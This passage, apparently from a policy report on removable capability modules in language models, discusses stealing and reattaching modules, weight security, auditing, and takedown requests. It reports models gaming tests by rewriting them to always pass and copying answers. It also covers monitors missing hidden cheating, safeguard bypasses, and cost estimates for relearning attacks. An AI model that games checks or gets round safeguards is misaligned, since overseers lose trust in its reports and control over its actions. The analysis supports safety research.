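| Relearning attack, up to 200 passes over 0.5 million tokens | Up to 105 million | Up to 0.66% | GRAM and filtered models resisted well |

The relearning attack could use more computing than the adapter's training did, but it had only about 1.3% of the virology text. The training settings also differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a thief with too few papers can't make up for the shortage by training on the same ones repeatedly.

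The module therefore saves a thief who already has the data and knows how to fine-tune a model only some preparation and a small computing bill. It is worth much more to a thief who lacks the data. Virology papers are mostly public, but a company might train a module on unpublished laboratory results or on its own records of successful break-ins. Anyone who stole that module would get what the model learned from that data. Lack of skill is probably a weaker barrier than it used to be, since coding agents can now write and run training programs.

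Larger models cost more to retrain, but the cost depends only on the size of the model and the amount of virology text, so pretraining on ten times as much general text wouldn't make the thief's job more expensive. For a model with 200 billion parameters, one pass over the same 40 million tokens would take about 33 chip-hours, spread over the many chips needed to hold the model. If the subject took 4 billion tokens to learn, the job would take about 3,300 chip-hours, or roughly $10,000 at $3 an hour, which few governments or criminal groups would find prohibitive.

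Scale may protect a developer more by raising the amount of data a thief needs. In the GRAM experiments, the virology text grew with the model, from about 40 million tokens at 800 million parameters to about 250 million at 5 billion. A thief who wants to match the larger model has to find that much text. A developer may also have trained a frontier model on virology tasks with reinforcement learning, using graders and exercises it never published. If that training shaped the module, training on papers alone wouldn't reproduce it.

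### Whether a stolen module fits another model

A thief may want to attach a module to a different model, such as the developer's next version or a stronger open-weight one. The evidence on whether this works comes from ordinary adapters and fine-tuning updates. A GRAM module might be harder to move because it is trained alongside its base model from the start of pretraining.

When a developer only trains the same model further, old adapters keep working, but less well. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied phones that store a user's habits in an adapter and then receive a new base model from the manufacturer. One update changed the weights of Qwen3-4B but kept its architecture. The old adapter still loaded, but its accuracy at predicting how a user would tag a film fell by 7.2 percentage points, and the model mistagged 23% of the films it had tagged correctly before the update.

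*ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) further trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news, in that order. After every stage, an adapter made for the original model did worse than it had on that model, but better than no adapter. Of the four stages, it did best after the last, so a developer can't assume that more training will make a stolen adapter fit worse. Xu and colleagues also used old adapters as starting points for new ones, which let them restore a service up to 8.9 times faster. A thief would need some relevant data to do the same.

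The size of the change between versions can matter a great deal. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, took the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and added it to another version:

θ_new + (θ_tuned − θ_old)

An update that taught Llama 3.0 to answer questions in Turkish raised Llama 3.1's score on a Turkish exam from 27.7% to 43.2% without any training. That matched the score of the model the update came from. The same approach did not help with Sinhala, where Llama 3.1 was already ahead.

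They also moved updates between five snapshots of one model, OLMo 2, taken at different points in its pretraining. The last snapshot scored 65.5% on school mathematics. Adding a mathematics update made for the previous snapshot raised that score to 77.1%, but adding one made for a much earlier snapshot lowered it to 19.6%.

A new architecture is a bigger obstacle. Between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, the developer removed some layers, replaced most of the attention layers with another type and enlarged the vocabulary from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000. An adapter for the old model can't even load. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, translate an update, τ, between models of different widths:

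τ_new = T_out τ_old T_inᵀ

The two T matrices line up the models' internal activity on the same inputs. In a test with image classifiers, the translation raised average accuracy from 58.8% to 66.6%, about a quarter of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning, which reached 90.4%. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) reports successfully moving adapters between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models without training data, but a method that works for a narrow task may lose much of a subject as broad as virology.

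A thief who has the old model as well as its module can avoid the problem of fit by using a method Chen and colleagues developed for phones. They run the old model with its adapter attached, record its answers, and train a new adapter to reproduce them on the new model. In the film test, this kept accuracy at its old level through three changes of architecture. For a 4-billion-parameter model, it took 38 minutes on a phone and used a fifth of the battery. When the phone had kept none of the user's films, the new model made up film descriptions for the old one to tag, which still recovered much of the accuracy.

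Choosing one of 15 tags is far easier to copy than virology, and the new model learns only what the questions bring out. But the result means that a developer can't count on its next release to make a stolen module useless. The thief can also keep using the old model.

A developer could make the module harder to reattach by training the public model further after removing it. The laboratory's version would then need either an unchanged copy of the old weights or a module retrained to fit the new ones. Either way, a thief who got into the laboratory's deployment would find a model and a module that work together.

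### Guarding the file

Official advice on protecting weights mostly concerns whole models, but much of it also applies to modules. An influential 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation, identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and defined five levels of security, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND recommends encrypting weights, isolating their storage, limiting access by role, keeping a central inventory of models and making regular backups. Backups are sensible for a module a laboratory depends on, but a developer that wants to delete a module has to find every backup first.

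The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a secure registry of every device and location that holds an unreleased model's parameters, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The code's security commitments last until the developer publishes the parameters or securely deletes them. A developer that published a model but held back its virology module would presumably still have to protect the module.

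Many developers rent their computers, so they also have to agree with the data centre on who protects what. A draft from NIST, the American standards agency, divides this responsibility among data-centre operators, their tenants and the owners of the models, though *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* notes that the draft focuses more on the operators' duties.

The SL5 draft is the most demanding of these documents. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want systems that handle the most sensitive weights to be kept in "weight enclaves", sealed-off networks that each occupy a single building and run only approved software. Two authorised people would have to approve sensitive operations on the weights. The draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves, so a developer could isolate the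 virology module from the public model by keeping them in separate enclaves.

The draft suggests enforcing the two-person rule by splitting secret knowledge between people. In a simple version, the developer encrypts the module with a key, K, and gives one person a random string, A, of the same length. A second person gets

B = K ⊕ A

where ⊕ compares the strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Combining A and B in the same way gives back K, but either one alone reveals nothing about it. An engineer who turned thief would need a partner.

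Another of the draft's defences protects a module less well than a whole model. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to limit how fast data can leave an enclave, so that copying a huge model would take impractically long even if nobody noticed. They acknowledge that this works only if the model is much larger than the data that has to leave. At 16 bits per parameter, each module in the GRAM test would take up about 98 megabytes, a sixteenth of the model's size. If copying the whole model took a year under the limit, copying one module would take about three weeks. Adapters can be smaller still. Chen and colleagues describe one that takes up 35 megabytes and has about 1% as many parameters as its base model. If copying that base model also took a year, copying the adapter would take about four days. A developer would have to base the limit on the size of its smallest sensitive file, or protect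 that file with other controls.

Encryption in storage also stops helping when the module is in use, because the chip has to work on the decrypted numbers. With confidential computing, the hardware is meant to shield the weights from the rest of the machine while it runs them. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' report ranked this fourth in importance and tamper-resistant hardware for holding weights eighth. Employees of Irregular, which sells AI security services, co-wrote the report, though RAND had independent reviewers check it for bias. Current chips don't meet the SL5 draft's requirements. For example, Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial products don't claim to withstand physical attacks.

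Separate storage therefore protects a module best when the module is rarely used. If a laboratory runs the virology version all day, the virology module stays in working memory alongside the model it works with.

### Open-weight models

Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer remove a module before publishing a model's weights. To do this, the developer has to delete the module's weights from the file, because if the module were only switched off, anyone with the published model could switch it back on. Once those weights are deleted, nobody can recover the module from the published files.

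If the developer keeps its own copy of the module, however, a thief needs only that small file, because the base model is already public. The published model never changes, so a stolen module will always fit it. The thief could also post the module online, and the developer could not recall it, just as it could not recall the model.

A model can relearn the capability whether or not the developer keeps the module, as it can after data filtering. Only one person has to find the relevant papers, train an adapter and publish it, and then others can download it without any data or skill of their own. So keeping the module probably adds little to the risk of an open-weight release when the training data is public. But if the data is secret, the stored module may be an outsider's only way to get the capability.

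## What a kept module adds to auditing and study

A developer that deletes a module also gives up the easiest way to find out what was in it. While the module exists, an auditor can run the same model twice on the same prompts, once with the module on and once with it off, and attribute the difference to the module. If B is whatever the auditor measures, such as the share of tasks on which the model cheats, then

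effect of the module = B(general weights + module) − B(general weights)

All the other weights are identical in the runs with and without the module, which is a much cleaner comparison than auditors usually get. A company that compares a new model with last year's can't tell which of the many changes between them caused a difference.

But the subtraction cancels whatever the two runs share. Suppose one model cheats on 60% of tasks with the module on and 30% with it off, while another cheats on 30% with it on and never with it off. The difference is 30 percentage points for both, but only the second model is fit to release after the module is deleted. A capability that lies wholly outside the module won't show up in the difference either. An auditor therefore has to look at both the difference and the rate with the module off.

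Comparing the model with the module on and off can also mislead an auditor about what the module contains. If the general weights have learned the same virology, switching the module off changes little, even if the module contains a lot of virology. If deleting the module damages the model in general, as it did in Cloud and colleagues' early test with words such as "virus", an auditor may conclude that the module contained knowledge of a subject when the model has become worse at everything. GRAM mostly avoids this second problem, because its performance on ordinary text hardly changes when a module is switched off.

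When a model has several modules, the effect of one may depend on which others are on. In a model with four modules, the virology module can be tested under eight on/off combinations of the other three. The six configurations that Roland and colleagues tested allow a comparison of the model with and without the virology module in only one of those eight combinations.

### Cheating in unfamiliar programming tasks

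The best example of such an audit comes from GRAFT, which collects cheating in an adapter called FORGET so that the developer can delete the adapter. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the arithmetic game, then gave it Python problems from HumanEval, a standard collection of short exercises, and LeetCode problems of the kind used in job interviews. They presented both sets in the game's format, with one file for the solution and another for the test. The table shows how often each model cheated. The totals in the last two rows are sums of the figures for each kind of cheating.

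| Model | HumanEval | LeetCode | LeetCode, copied answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.4% | 11.5% | 8.8% |
| GRAFT, FORGET on | 8.7% | 39.6% | 30.8% |
| GRAFT, FORGET deleted | 1.2% | 9.9% | 7.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | about 29% | about 63% | 31.2% |
| Penalty on flagged attempts | about 7% | about 39% | 28.8% |

With FORGET on, the model mostly replaced the HumanEval test with one that always passes, as it had practised in the game. On LeetCode it mostly copied the expected answers, which it couldn't have practised because each puzzle in the game has a single case and no hidden tests. FORGET had therefore learned something broader than rewriting tests, perhaps a tendency to take whatever shortcut a task allows.

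That readiness depended on the format. Ward and colleagues tried five less similar formats, and cheating carried over only to the one where the model could see the tests but not edit them. In that format, it copied answers on 40.6% of LeetCode problems, compared with 12.3% for the original model.

A developer can use these results to decide how to test the version it plans to release. It would want tests with visible answers, in formats close to those used in training, and it would look for more than rewritten test files. If it had deleted FORGET without first running it on other tasks, it would have seen a model that cheats about as often as before and wouldn't have known what the adapter had learned.

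However, the cheating rate with FORGET on varied widely between training runs. Ward and colleagues repeated the training with eight random seeds, and the standard deviation was 15.1 percentage points on LeetCode and 7.7 on HumanEval. The HumanEval figure is nearly as large as the average, so some of the eight adapters probably had very little effect there. A developer who trains only one adapter could get a result anywhere in this range.

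LeetCode was also not entirely new to the model. With FORGET switched off, GRAFT trained its other adapter, RETAIN, on tasks from a version of LeetCode that gave no opportunity to cheat. That practice may have helped keep the cheating rate low after the deletion. The pattern was the same but smaller on HumanEval, which had no such role in training.

A developer could have discovered that cheating spreads without a removable module, from a saved copy of a normally trained model. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning copied answers on LeetCode about as often as the GRAFT model with FORGET on. The penalised model also cheated heavily on LeetCode, although it had stopped using the trick that the monitor could detect in the game. Testing a model on a second set of tasks is a good audit whether or not the model has a removable module.

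The module makes the cause easier to identify. Ordinary reinforcement learning also damaged the model, which passed 19.5% of the hidden LeetCode tests, down from 28.7% before training. Its cheating is therefore hard to separate from its general decline. The GRAFT model passed 27.2% with FORGET on and 31.3% with FORGET deleted, so deleting FORGET changed the model's ability much less than it changed its cheating.

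A kept FORGET adapter could also help a developer test its monitors. GRAFT doesn't penalise flagged attempts, so training gives the model no incentive to hide its cheating. In the six small environments, the model with FORGET on never shifted towards the kinds of cheating that the monitor missed. A developer could switch FORGET on, collect many cheating attempts and see how many a new monitor catches.

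An auditor could collect honest attempts from the same model with FORGET off. That might avoid the flaw in the steering-vector project, whose cheating examples came from a different model. But nobody has tried using FORGET this way, and a monitor that catches undisguised cheating may still miss cheating that a model has learned to hide.

### What a module contributes to each word

An average score gives an auditor little idea of what a module has learned. Roland and colleagues looked more closely by measuring how much harder each token becomes to predict without the module:

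increase in loss = ln p_baseline − ln p_model

Here p_baseline is the probability that a model trained on all the data assigns to the correct token, and p_model is the probability that the model under test assigns to it. If the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the loss rises by about 1.6.

They did this for three sentences, one each about a herpes virus, attacks on computer models and nuclear fission, and shaded each token by the size of the increase. They set the scale with a model trained on filtered data, so the darkest shade meant an increase close to that model's largest increases.

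With the modules off, the increases were concentrated in a few words. These words included "latency", "expression" and "viral" in the sentence about the herpes virus, and "fission" and "scission" in the sentence about fission. The values for grammatical words and general vocabulary hardly changed. When the matching module was on, the increases almost disappeared.

An auditor could use this method to check whether a module's contents match its label. The cybersecurity sentence, for example, is about tricking a machine-learning model into misclassifying its inputs, and the loss rose on words such as "attack" and "misclassify". Knowing that vocabulary is very different from knowing how to break into a company's network. If a developer's cybersecurity module contained plenty of that vocabulary but no knowledge of network intrusion, the developer would have isolated the wrong subject, and a single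 score for "cybersecurity" might not reveal the mistake. The developer could check by comparing its own model with the module on and off, without needing a separate baseline model.

The method is much less useful for deciding whether knowledge is gone. MaxEnt, the unlearning method whose effects were mostly reversed by a short fine-tuning run, produced the same pattern of shading as GRAM. An auditor looking only at the shaded sentences couldn't tell missing knowledge from knowledge the model still has but doesn't use. Roland and colleagues also chose the three sentences to illustrate the effect, so the examples don't show how often the pattern is this clear.

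### Tracing an answer to its source

NULLs, the models that give each Wikipedia article its own selection of neurons, could allow a more ambitious kind of audit. Ghosal and colleagues propose switching a source's neurons on and off to estimate how much that source contributed to the model's behavior. The alternative is to retrain the model without the source, which would take far too much computation to repeat for each of six million articles.

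The proposal depends on whether a model with a source switched off behaves like one that never saw it. The evidence for this is fairly good. Ghosal and colleagues measured knowledge of a fact with a truth ratio:

truth ratio = probability of the correct answer ÷ average probability of plausible wrong answers

The researchers adjusted each probability for the length of the answer and counted the model as knowing a fact if the ratio was above 1. By this measure, the close match with retraining held on average even for facts that the retrained model could still work out. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would make the model recite the Harry Potter books. With the books' neurons turned off, the search did about as well as it did against a model that had never trained on the books.

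Attribution has a problem that removal doesn't. If two articles contain the same fact, switching off either one leaves the model's answer unchanged, so the answer isn't attributed to either. This is useful for finding redundant documents, one of the applications Ghosal and colleagues suggest, but much less useful to a developer trying to find out where a model learned a dangerous laboratory method. If a thousand papers contain the method, switching them off one at a time won't identify any of them as a source.

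The measured effect also depends on how the developer built the model. In tests on a quarter of Wikipedia, Ghosal and colleagues varied the number of neurons assigned to each article from 50 to 250. The average truth ratio rose from about 1 to about 5.8 with an article's neurons on, but showed no consistent change with them off. The articles were the same throughout, so an auditor can't treat the size of the difference as a measure of a source's influence alone. When an article's neurons were off, the experiments used those of the most similar article, so the result also depends partly on what that other article contains.

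Checking every source would be feasible for a small model. Scoring text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so testing a 100-token answer against all six million articles would take a 1-billion-parameter model about 50 minutes on one data-centre chip. A model 200 times larger would need about a week of chip time per answer, so its auditors would probably test only a shortlist of likely sources. Ghosal and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether the attributions are reliable.

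### Evaluators who don't have a module

Evaluators can already learn a great deal about dangerous capabilities by testing a model with its safeguards switched off. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models this way in December 2026, using a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as having no intentionally planted route for an attacker. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two newer models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

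The institute warns that these results show what someone might get by defeating the models' safeguards or stealing their weights, not how the models behave in public deployment with safeguards on. Governments often most want to know what the models can do without safeguards, and testers can measure this without a module.

If a company said that its public model can't break into networks because its hacking module is off, evaluators could also test that claim by running that version on Zero Energy, then fine-tuning it and trying again. Nobody has published a test like this. GRAM's results cover only text prediction, and a model with strong general coding skill might do better on a network than evaluators would expect from those scores.

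Evaluators would need only the version without the module for most of this test, and would use the module as a control. If the model fails with the module off and succeeds with it on, given the same instructions and tools, they can rule out a badly designed test as the reason for the failure. If they had no module to switch on, a failure could mean either that the capability is missing or that they didn't know how to bring it out.

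Researchers can also create bad behaviour on purpose to study it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and then asked teams who didn't know the objective to investigate. The organisers knew the answer, so they could judge whether the teams had found it. A January 2026 study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* tested whether audits before deployment catch models trained to sabotage the company.

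A purpose-built model is better than a kept module for this kind of practice, because the researchers choose what the auditors have to find. With a FORGET adapter, the developer knows only that the adapter learned from flagged attempts, and has to investigate what else it learned. The disadvantage of a purpose-built model is that planted misbehaviour may not resemble what a company's training produces by accident.

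FORGET comes closer to the accidental kind, since the model learned to cheat by being rewarded for it. But the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on examples that included some cheating, so that it would start to cheat more consistently. So the adapter is only partly an example of naturally occurring misbehaviour.

Saved copies from different stages of training are another option, and most developers already have them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions did what the grader wanted more often. This comparison shows a tendency growing during training, which a single module can't show. But training had also changed the later versions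 in other ways, so the comparison identifies the cause less precisely than a module would.

### Rebuilding a module when someone needs it

A developer that favours deletion can argue that it doesn't need to keep the module, because it can make another from saved training data, logs and code. The cost of remaking a module varies greatly.

Training a virology module takes little computing. Roland and colleagues' adapter took about 0.5% of the computing used for pretraining. The developer has to keep the virology papers, unless they are public and it can collect them again.

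The small GRAFT experiments are also cheap to repeat. Ward and colleagues have published their code, and the arithmetic game took 200 training steps of 1,088 attempts each, or about 218,000 in total. They don't give the cost, but if an attempt averages 1,000 tokens, generating the attempts and training on them takes very roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about ten hours on a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. Generating text uses chips much less efficiently than that, but even ten times as many hours would cost only about $300 at $3 an hour.

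A company's real reinforcement learning could cost many thousands of times more. FORGET learns alongside RETAIN throughout the run, so reproducing it faithfully would mean repeating the whole run. Training a new adapter only on the flagged attempts in the logs would be cheaper. Ward and colleagues trained an adapter this way for one of their comparisons with Qwen3-32B. But an adapter trained on fixed records isn't rewarded for new tricks it produces during training, so it may not contain the same habits as the one the developer deleted.

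Even an exact repeat of the procedure might produce a noticeably different module. The eight versions of FORGET, made with the same procedure but different random seeds, varied widely in their effects on LeetCode and HumanEval. A rebuilt adapter is good enough for studying what GRAFT tends to produce, but it is weaker evidence about what one particular training run produced, which an investigator would want to know if a released model later caused problems.

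That investigator would still have the released model and could see from the logs which cheating attempts the training had rewarded. In most cases those are probably more informative than the deleted adapter. With the original adapter, though, the investigator could also see how the model behaves with it on in situations that nobody thought to test before release. In Ward and colleagues' experiments, whether FORGET seemed harmless depended on the prompt's format, so a later investigator might well have a new format to try.

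A developer that wants to delete the adapter anyway can reduce this loss by testing the model first. It can run the model on as many tasks and formats as is practical, once with FORGET on and once with it off, and save both sets of answers. Unlike the adapter, these records can't be loaded into a model to make it cheat, and other researchers could use them to check the comparison without access to the adapter.

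## When a capability must be restorable and when it must be deleted

OpenAI and Anthropic already give some laboratories and security teams more help with biology and hacking than the public gets. They do this by vetting customers and loosening safeguards, without removable modules.

### Access by account

An organisation that wants more help with biology can apply through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. It must prove who it is and describe research that fits its institution's mission, and it may use the models only for work OpenAI approves. It must also control insider risks, for example by regularly reviewing who has access, and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can end the access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

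In cybersecurity, permission to use a capability can be tied to one person's account. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a programme whose individual members must pass a government ID check. Since 1 September 2026 they must also log in with a hardware-backed passkey, or their accounts return to standard access. OpenAI warns in *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for dual-use cybersecurity work, that it doesn't expect such checks to prevent all misuse.

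Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists one verification programme for security teams and another for life scientists. Approved users get the same underlying model as the public, with looser safeguards. By default, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

Roland and colleagues object that vetting gives users access to a whole model or none of it. This seems too strong for Anthropic's programmes, which loosen safeguards by subject. The public version, Fable 5.2, also isn't much weaker than Mythos 5.2 at general science. On one test of scientific research by agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

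Modules would mainly add robustness. A laboratory approved for virology would run a model with its hacking module off, so a jailbreak that got past the classifiers would expose much less hacking knowledge. But the same virology module could be used for a vaccine project or a weapons project, so OpenAI would still need its list of approved uses and its right to cut a customer off to govern what the laboratory does with the virology.

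A developer can also share the results of a capability without giving customers direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and return only a finished result, such as a suggested patch, so the user has no way to ask for an attack. Modules might work well with this arrangement, since the developer could turn the hacking module on for a scanning tool and leave it off in a chatbot.

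### Who decides

At present, AI companies mostly decide who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power, because these companies help choose which defenders can use the most advanced tools.

Governments can also restrict access to AI models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic's Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. It later said that the government's concerns followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities.

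If Fable's hacking knowledge had been in a module, Anthropic might have offered to remove it and keep the rest of the service running. But officials would have had to believe that the module held the whole capability, and nobody has shown that this is possible for a model of that size. A module could narrow such an order, but it wouldn't settle whether the company or the government should have the final say.

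### When the category is wrong

Anthropic knew that blocking almost all biology at Fable 5's launch would frustrate legitimate users. It gave the classifier a safety margin, which also blocked requests that were very likely harmless, so that it could release the model for other work while it refined the boundary. Rewriting the rules with advice from outside experts took several weeks. If a developer had instead filtered the same biology out of its pretraining data, the model wouldn't have learned it, and rewriting the rules wouldn't have made it available.

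Knowledge that seems only dangerous sometimes turns out to be useful. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A developer that removes toxicology from its model could make the model less helpful for finding similar drugs.

Defenders may also need knowledge of attacks. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave its strongest model to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar models. It couldn't have done this if it had erased the ability to hack from every copy. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* similarly argues that institutions which detect and respond to biological threats need equally powerful tools.

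A module only partly solves the problem of a badly drawn category. A developer that has put all of toxicology in one module can give doctors the whole module or nothing. To give them only the harmless part, it would probably have to train an adapter on the harmless papers, and a developer that had filtered those papers out of its training data could do the same.

### The price of putting it back

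Suppose a developer wants five versions of a model, one that excludes four dual-use subjects and four that each include a different one of those subjects. The table shows how much training this takes, measured in full pretraining runs. The adapter figures use the earlier estimate of 0.5% of pretraining per subject.

| Method | Cost of five versions | Restoring one subject |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 5 runs | 1 more run, if that version doesn't exist yet |
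| GRAM | 1 run | No training |
| Filtered base with four adapters | About 1.02 runs | No training, or about 0.005 of a run to make the adapter |

GRAM's fivefold saving is relative to repeated pretraining, and adapters save almost as much. A developer that wants only two versions, one with virology and one without, would halve its cost with either method.

In an emergency such as a new epidemic, switching a module back on is faster than training the capability back in. But the developer would still want to test the restored model before a laboratory relied on it, and testing could take longer than training a small adapter. The case for keeping a module ready is strongest if the developer regularly tests the model with the module on.

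A simple way to weigh the choice is to keep the module if

p × R > q × H

Here p is the chance that somebody legitimate will need the capability, and R is the money and time needed to rebuild it. The chance of theft or misuse is q, and H is the harm the stored module would allow beyond what a thief could do without it. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, but R and H tend to rise and fall together. If the virology papers are public, both the developer and a thief can rebuild the module easily, so it matters less whether the developer keeps it.

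If a module was trained on secret data, the developer can rebuild it cheaply after deletion only by keeping the data, which a thief can then steal instead. For example, if a developer deletes a module trained on its own records of successful break-ins but keeps the records, a thief can still steal them, though they are less convenient than the module.

### Whether a model needs to know what it refuses

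Another argument for keeping harmful knowledge is that a model may need it to recognise a harmful request. Rathi and Radford's refusal tests are evidence against this only for the stronger version of token filtering, which doubled refusals of medical questions. With the milder version, in which a model reads the medical words but doesn't learn to predict them, the model refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one, and document filtering worked badly.

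Rathi and Radford suggest that the model simply learns to refuse unfamiliar words. That would also explain why earlier studies of toxic language found the opposite. Most words in a toxic sentence also appear in harmless ones, so a model that has seen little toxic text can't recognise the sentence by looking for unfamiliar words.

Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could tell medical words from others nearly as well for the filtered models as for the unfiltered one, but for the filtered models they did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model can learn to refuse all medical questions, but would probably have trouble refusing questions about one branch of medicine while answering questions about another.

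That would be a problem for a developer that wants its public model to explain how vaccines work but refuse to help make a virus more dangerous. The developer could use a separate classifier with the relevant knowledge to handle refusals, as Anthropic does with Fable, and leave that knowledge out of the main model. Anyone running a stolen copy could remove the classifier, but the model would still lack the knowledge.

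A removable module complicates refusal training. If the model learns to refuse virology questions with the module off, it may be refusing because the words are unfamiliar. Switching the module on makes those words familiar, so the refusals might disappear. An approved laboratory would want most of them to disappear, but not the refusal to design a weapon. Roland and colleagues haven't tested whether this happens with GRAM.

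### When switching it off isn't enough

A person who wants private details removed, or a publisher that wants its articles removed, has no reason to want the capability restored. Ghosal and colleagues give the example of the *New York Times* demanding the removal of an investigative article about a company's environmental violations. The model should lose the article's distinctive passages and the names of internal whistleblowers, but keep what it learned about environmental law from other sources.

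NULLs give each source its own selection of neurons. To remove a source's influence, a developer can stop activating its neurons, which leaves every weight unchanged and can be reversed, or set the weights attached to those neurons to zero, which is permanent. Ghosal and colleagues tested only the reversible method.

The reversible version is a weak form of deletion. The system uses the article's title to determine which neurons to activate, so anyone with the weights, the code and the title can activate them again. The publisher would have to rely on the developer never doing so, and on nobody stealing the weights.

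Zeroing is hard to repeat many times, because the articles share neurons. Each one uses 100 of the 8,000 in the pool, chosen at random, so the share of the pool that survives k deletions is about

(1 − 100/8,000)ᵏ

After 55 deletions, half the pool would be gone. After 100, about 72% would be gone, and the other articles would on average have lost the same share of their own neurons. It is unclear how much knowledge the model would lose with them. To keep 90% of the pool through 1,000 deletions, the developer would need about 950,000 of these neurons in each layer.

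If five articles mention someone's home address and one is removed, NULLs would still keep the address as shared knowledge. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that copyright claims might call for grouping text by author or publisher and privacy requests for treating each document separately, but they haven't tested the method on real takedown requests.

GRAM also fits these claims poorly, because its general weights learn from some of the labelled text, and deleting a module would leave part of that text's influence behind. An adapter on a filtered base model fits them better. If the base model's training data contained no copy of the disputed text, deleting the adapter leaves a model that never trained on it.

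Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which made a photo-storage app, to delete facial-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in a 2024 opinion that authorities could order a company to erase unlawfully processed training data or, where proportionate, the model itself.

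Courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models were reproductions under copyright law. The same month, the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy, because it didn't store the works it had trained on. Both were first-instance rulings, and neither concerned a removable module.

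Under the Munich court's reasoning, a module that can recite song lyrics would presumably still contain a copy of them while switched off, though under the London court's reasoning there might be no copy to delete. A developer that expects copyright claims would be safer with a module it can destroy completely, along with its backups and training text.

### Behaviour that no customer needs

OpenAI's biology form asks applicants what they need the model for, but it's hard to think of a good reason a customer could give for needing a coding model that rewrites the tests it's supposed to pass. Researchers have some use for a module that cheats, but they can study it in a closed environment before release or train another one.

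The calculation for reward hacking therefore differs from the one for virology. A thief would gain little from an adapter that makes a model cheat on programming tasks. But p is close to zero outside research, and if somebody left the adapter attached by mistake, the developer's own coding agents would start cheating.

A developer has little reason to put a cheating module back, even after removing too much by mistake. Deleting GRAFT's FORGET adapter may remove some of the model's real skill at the task, but reattaching it would also bring back the cheating. The developer would do better to train the remaining model further on tasks where it can't cheat.
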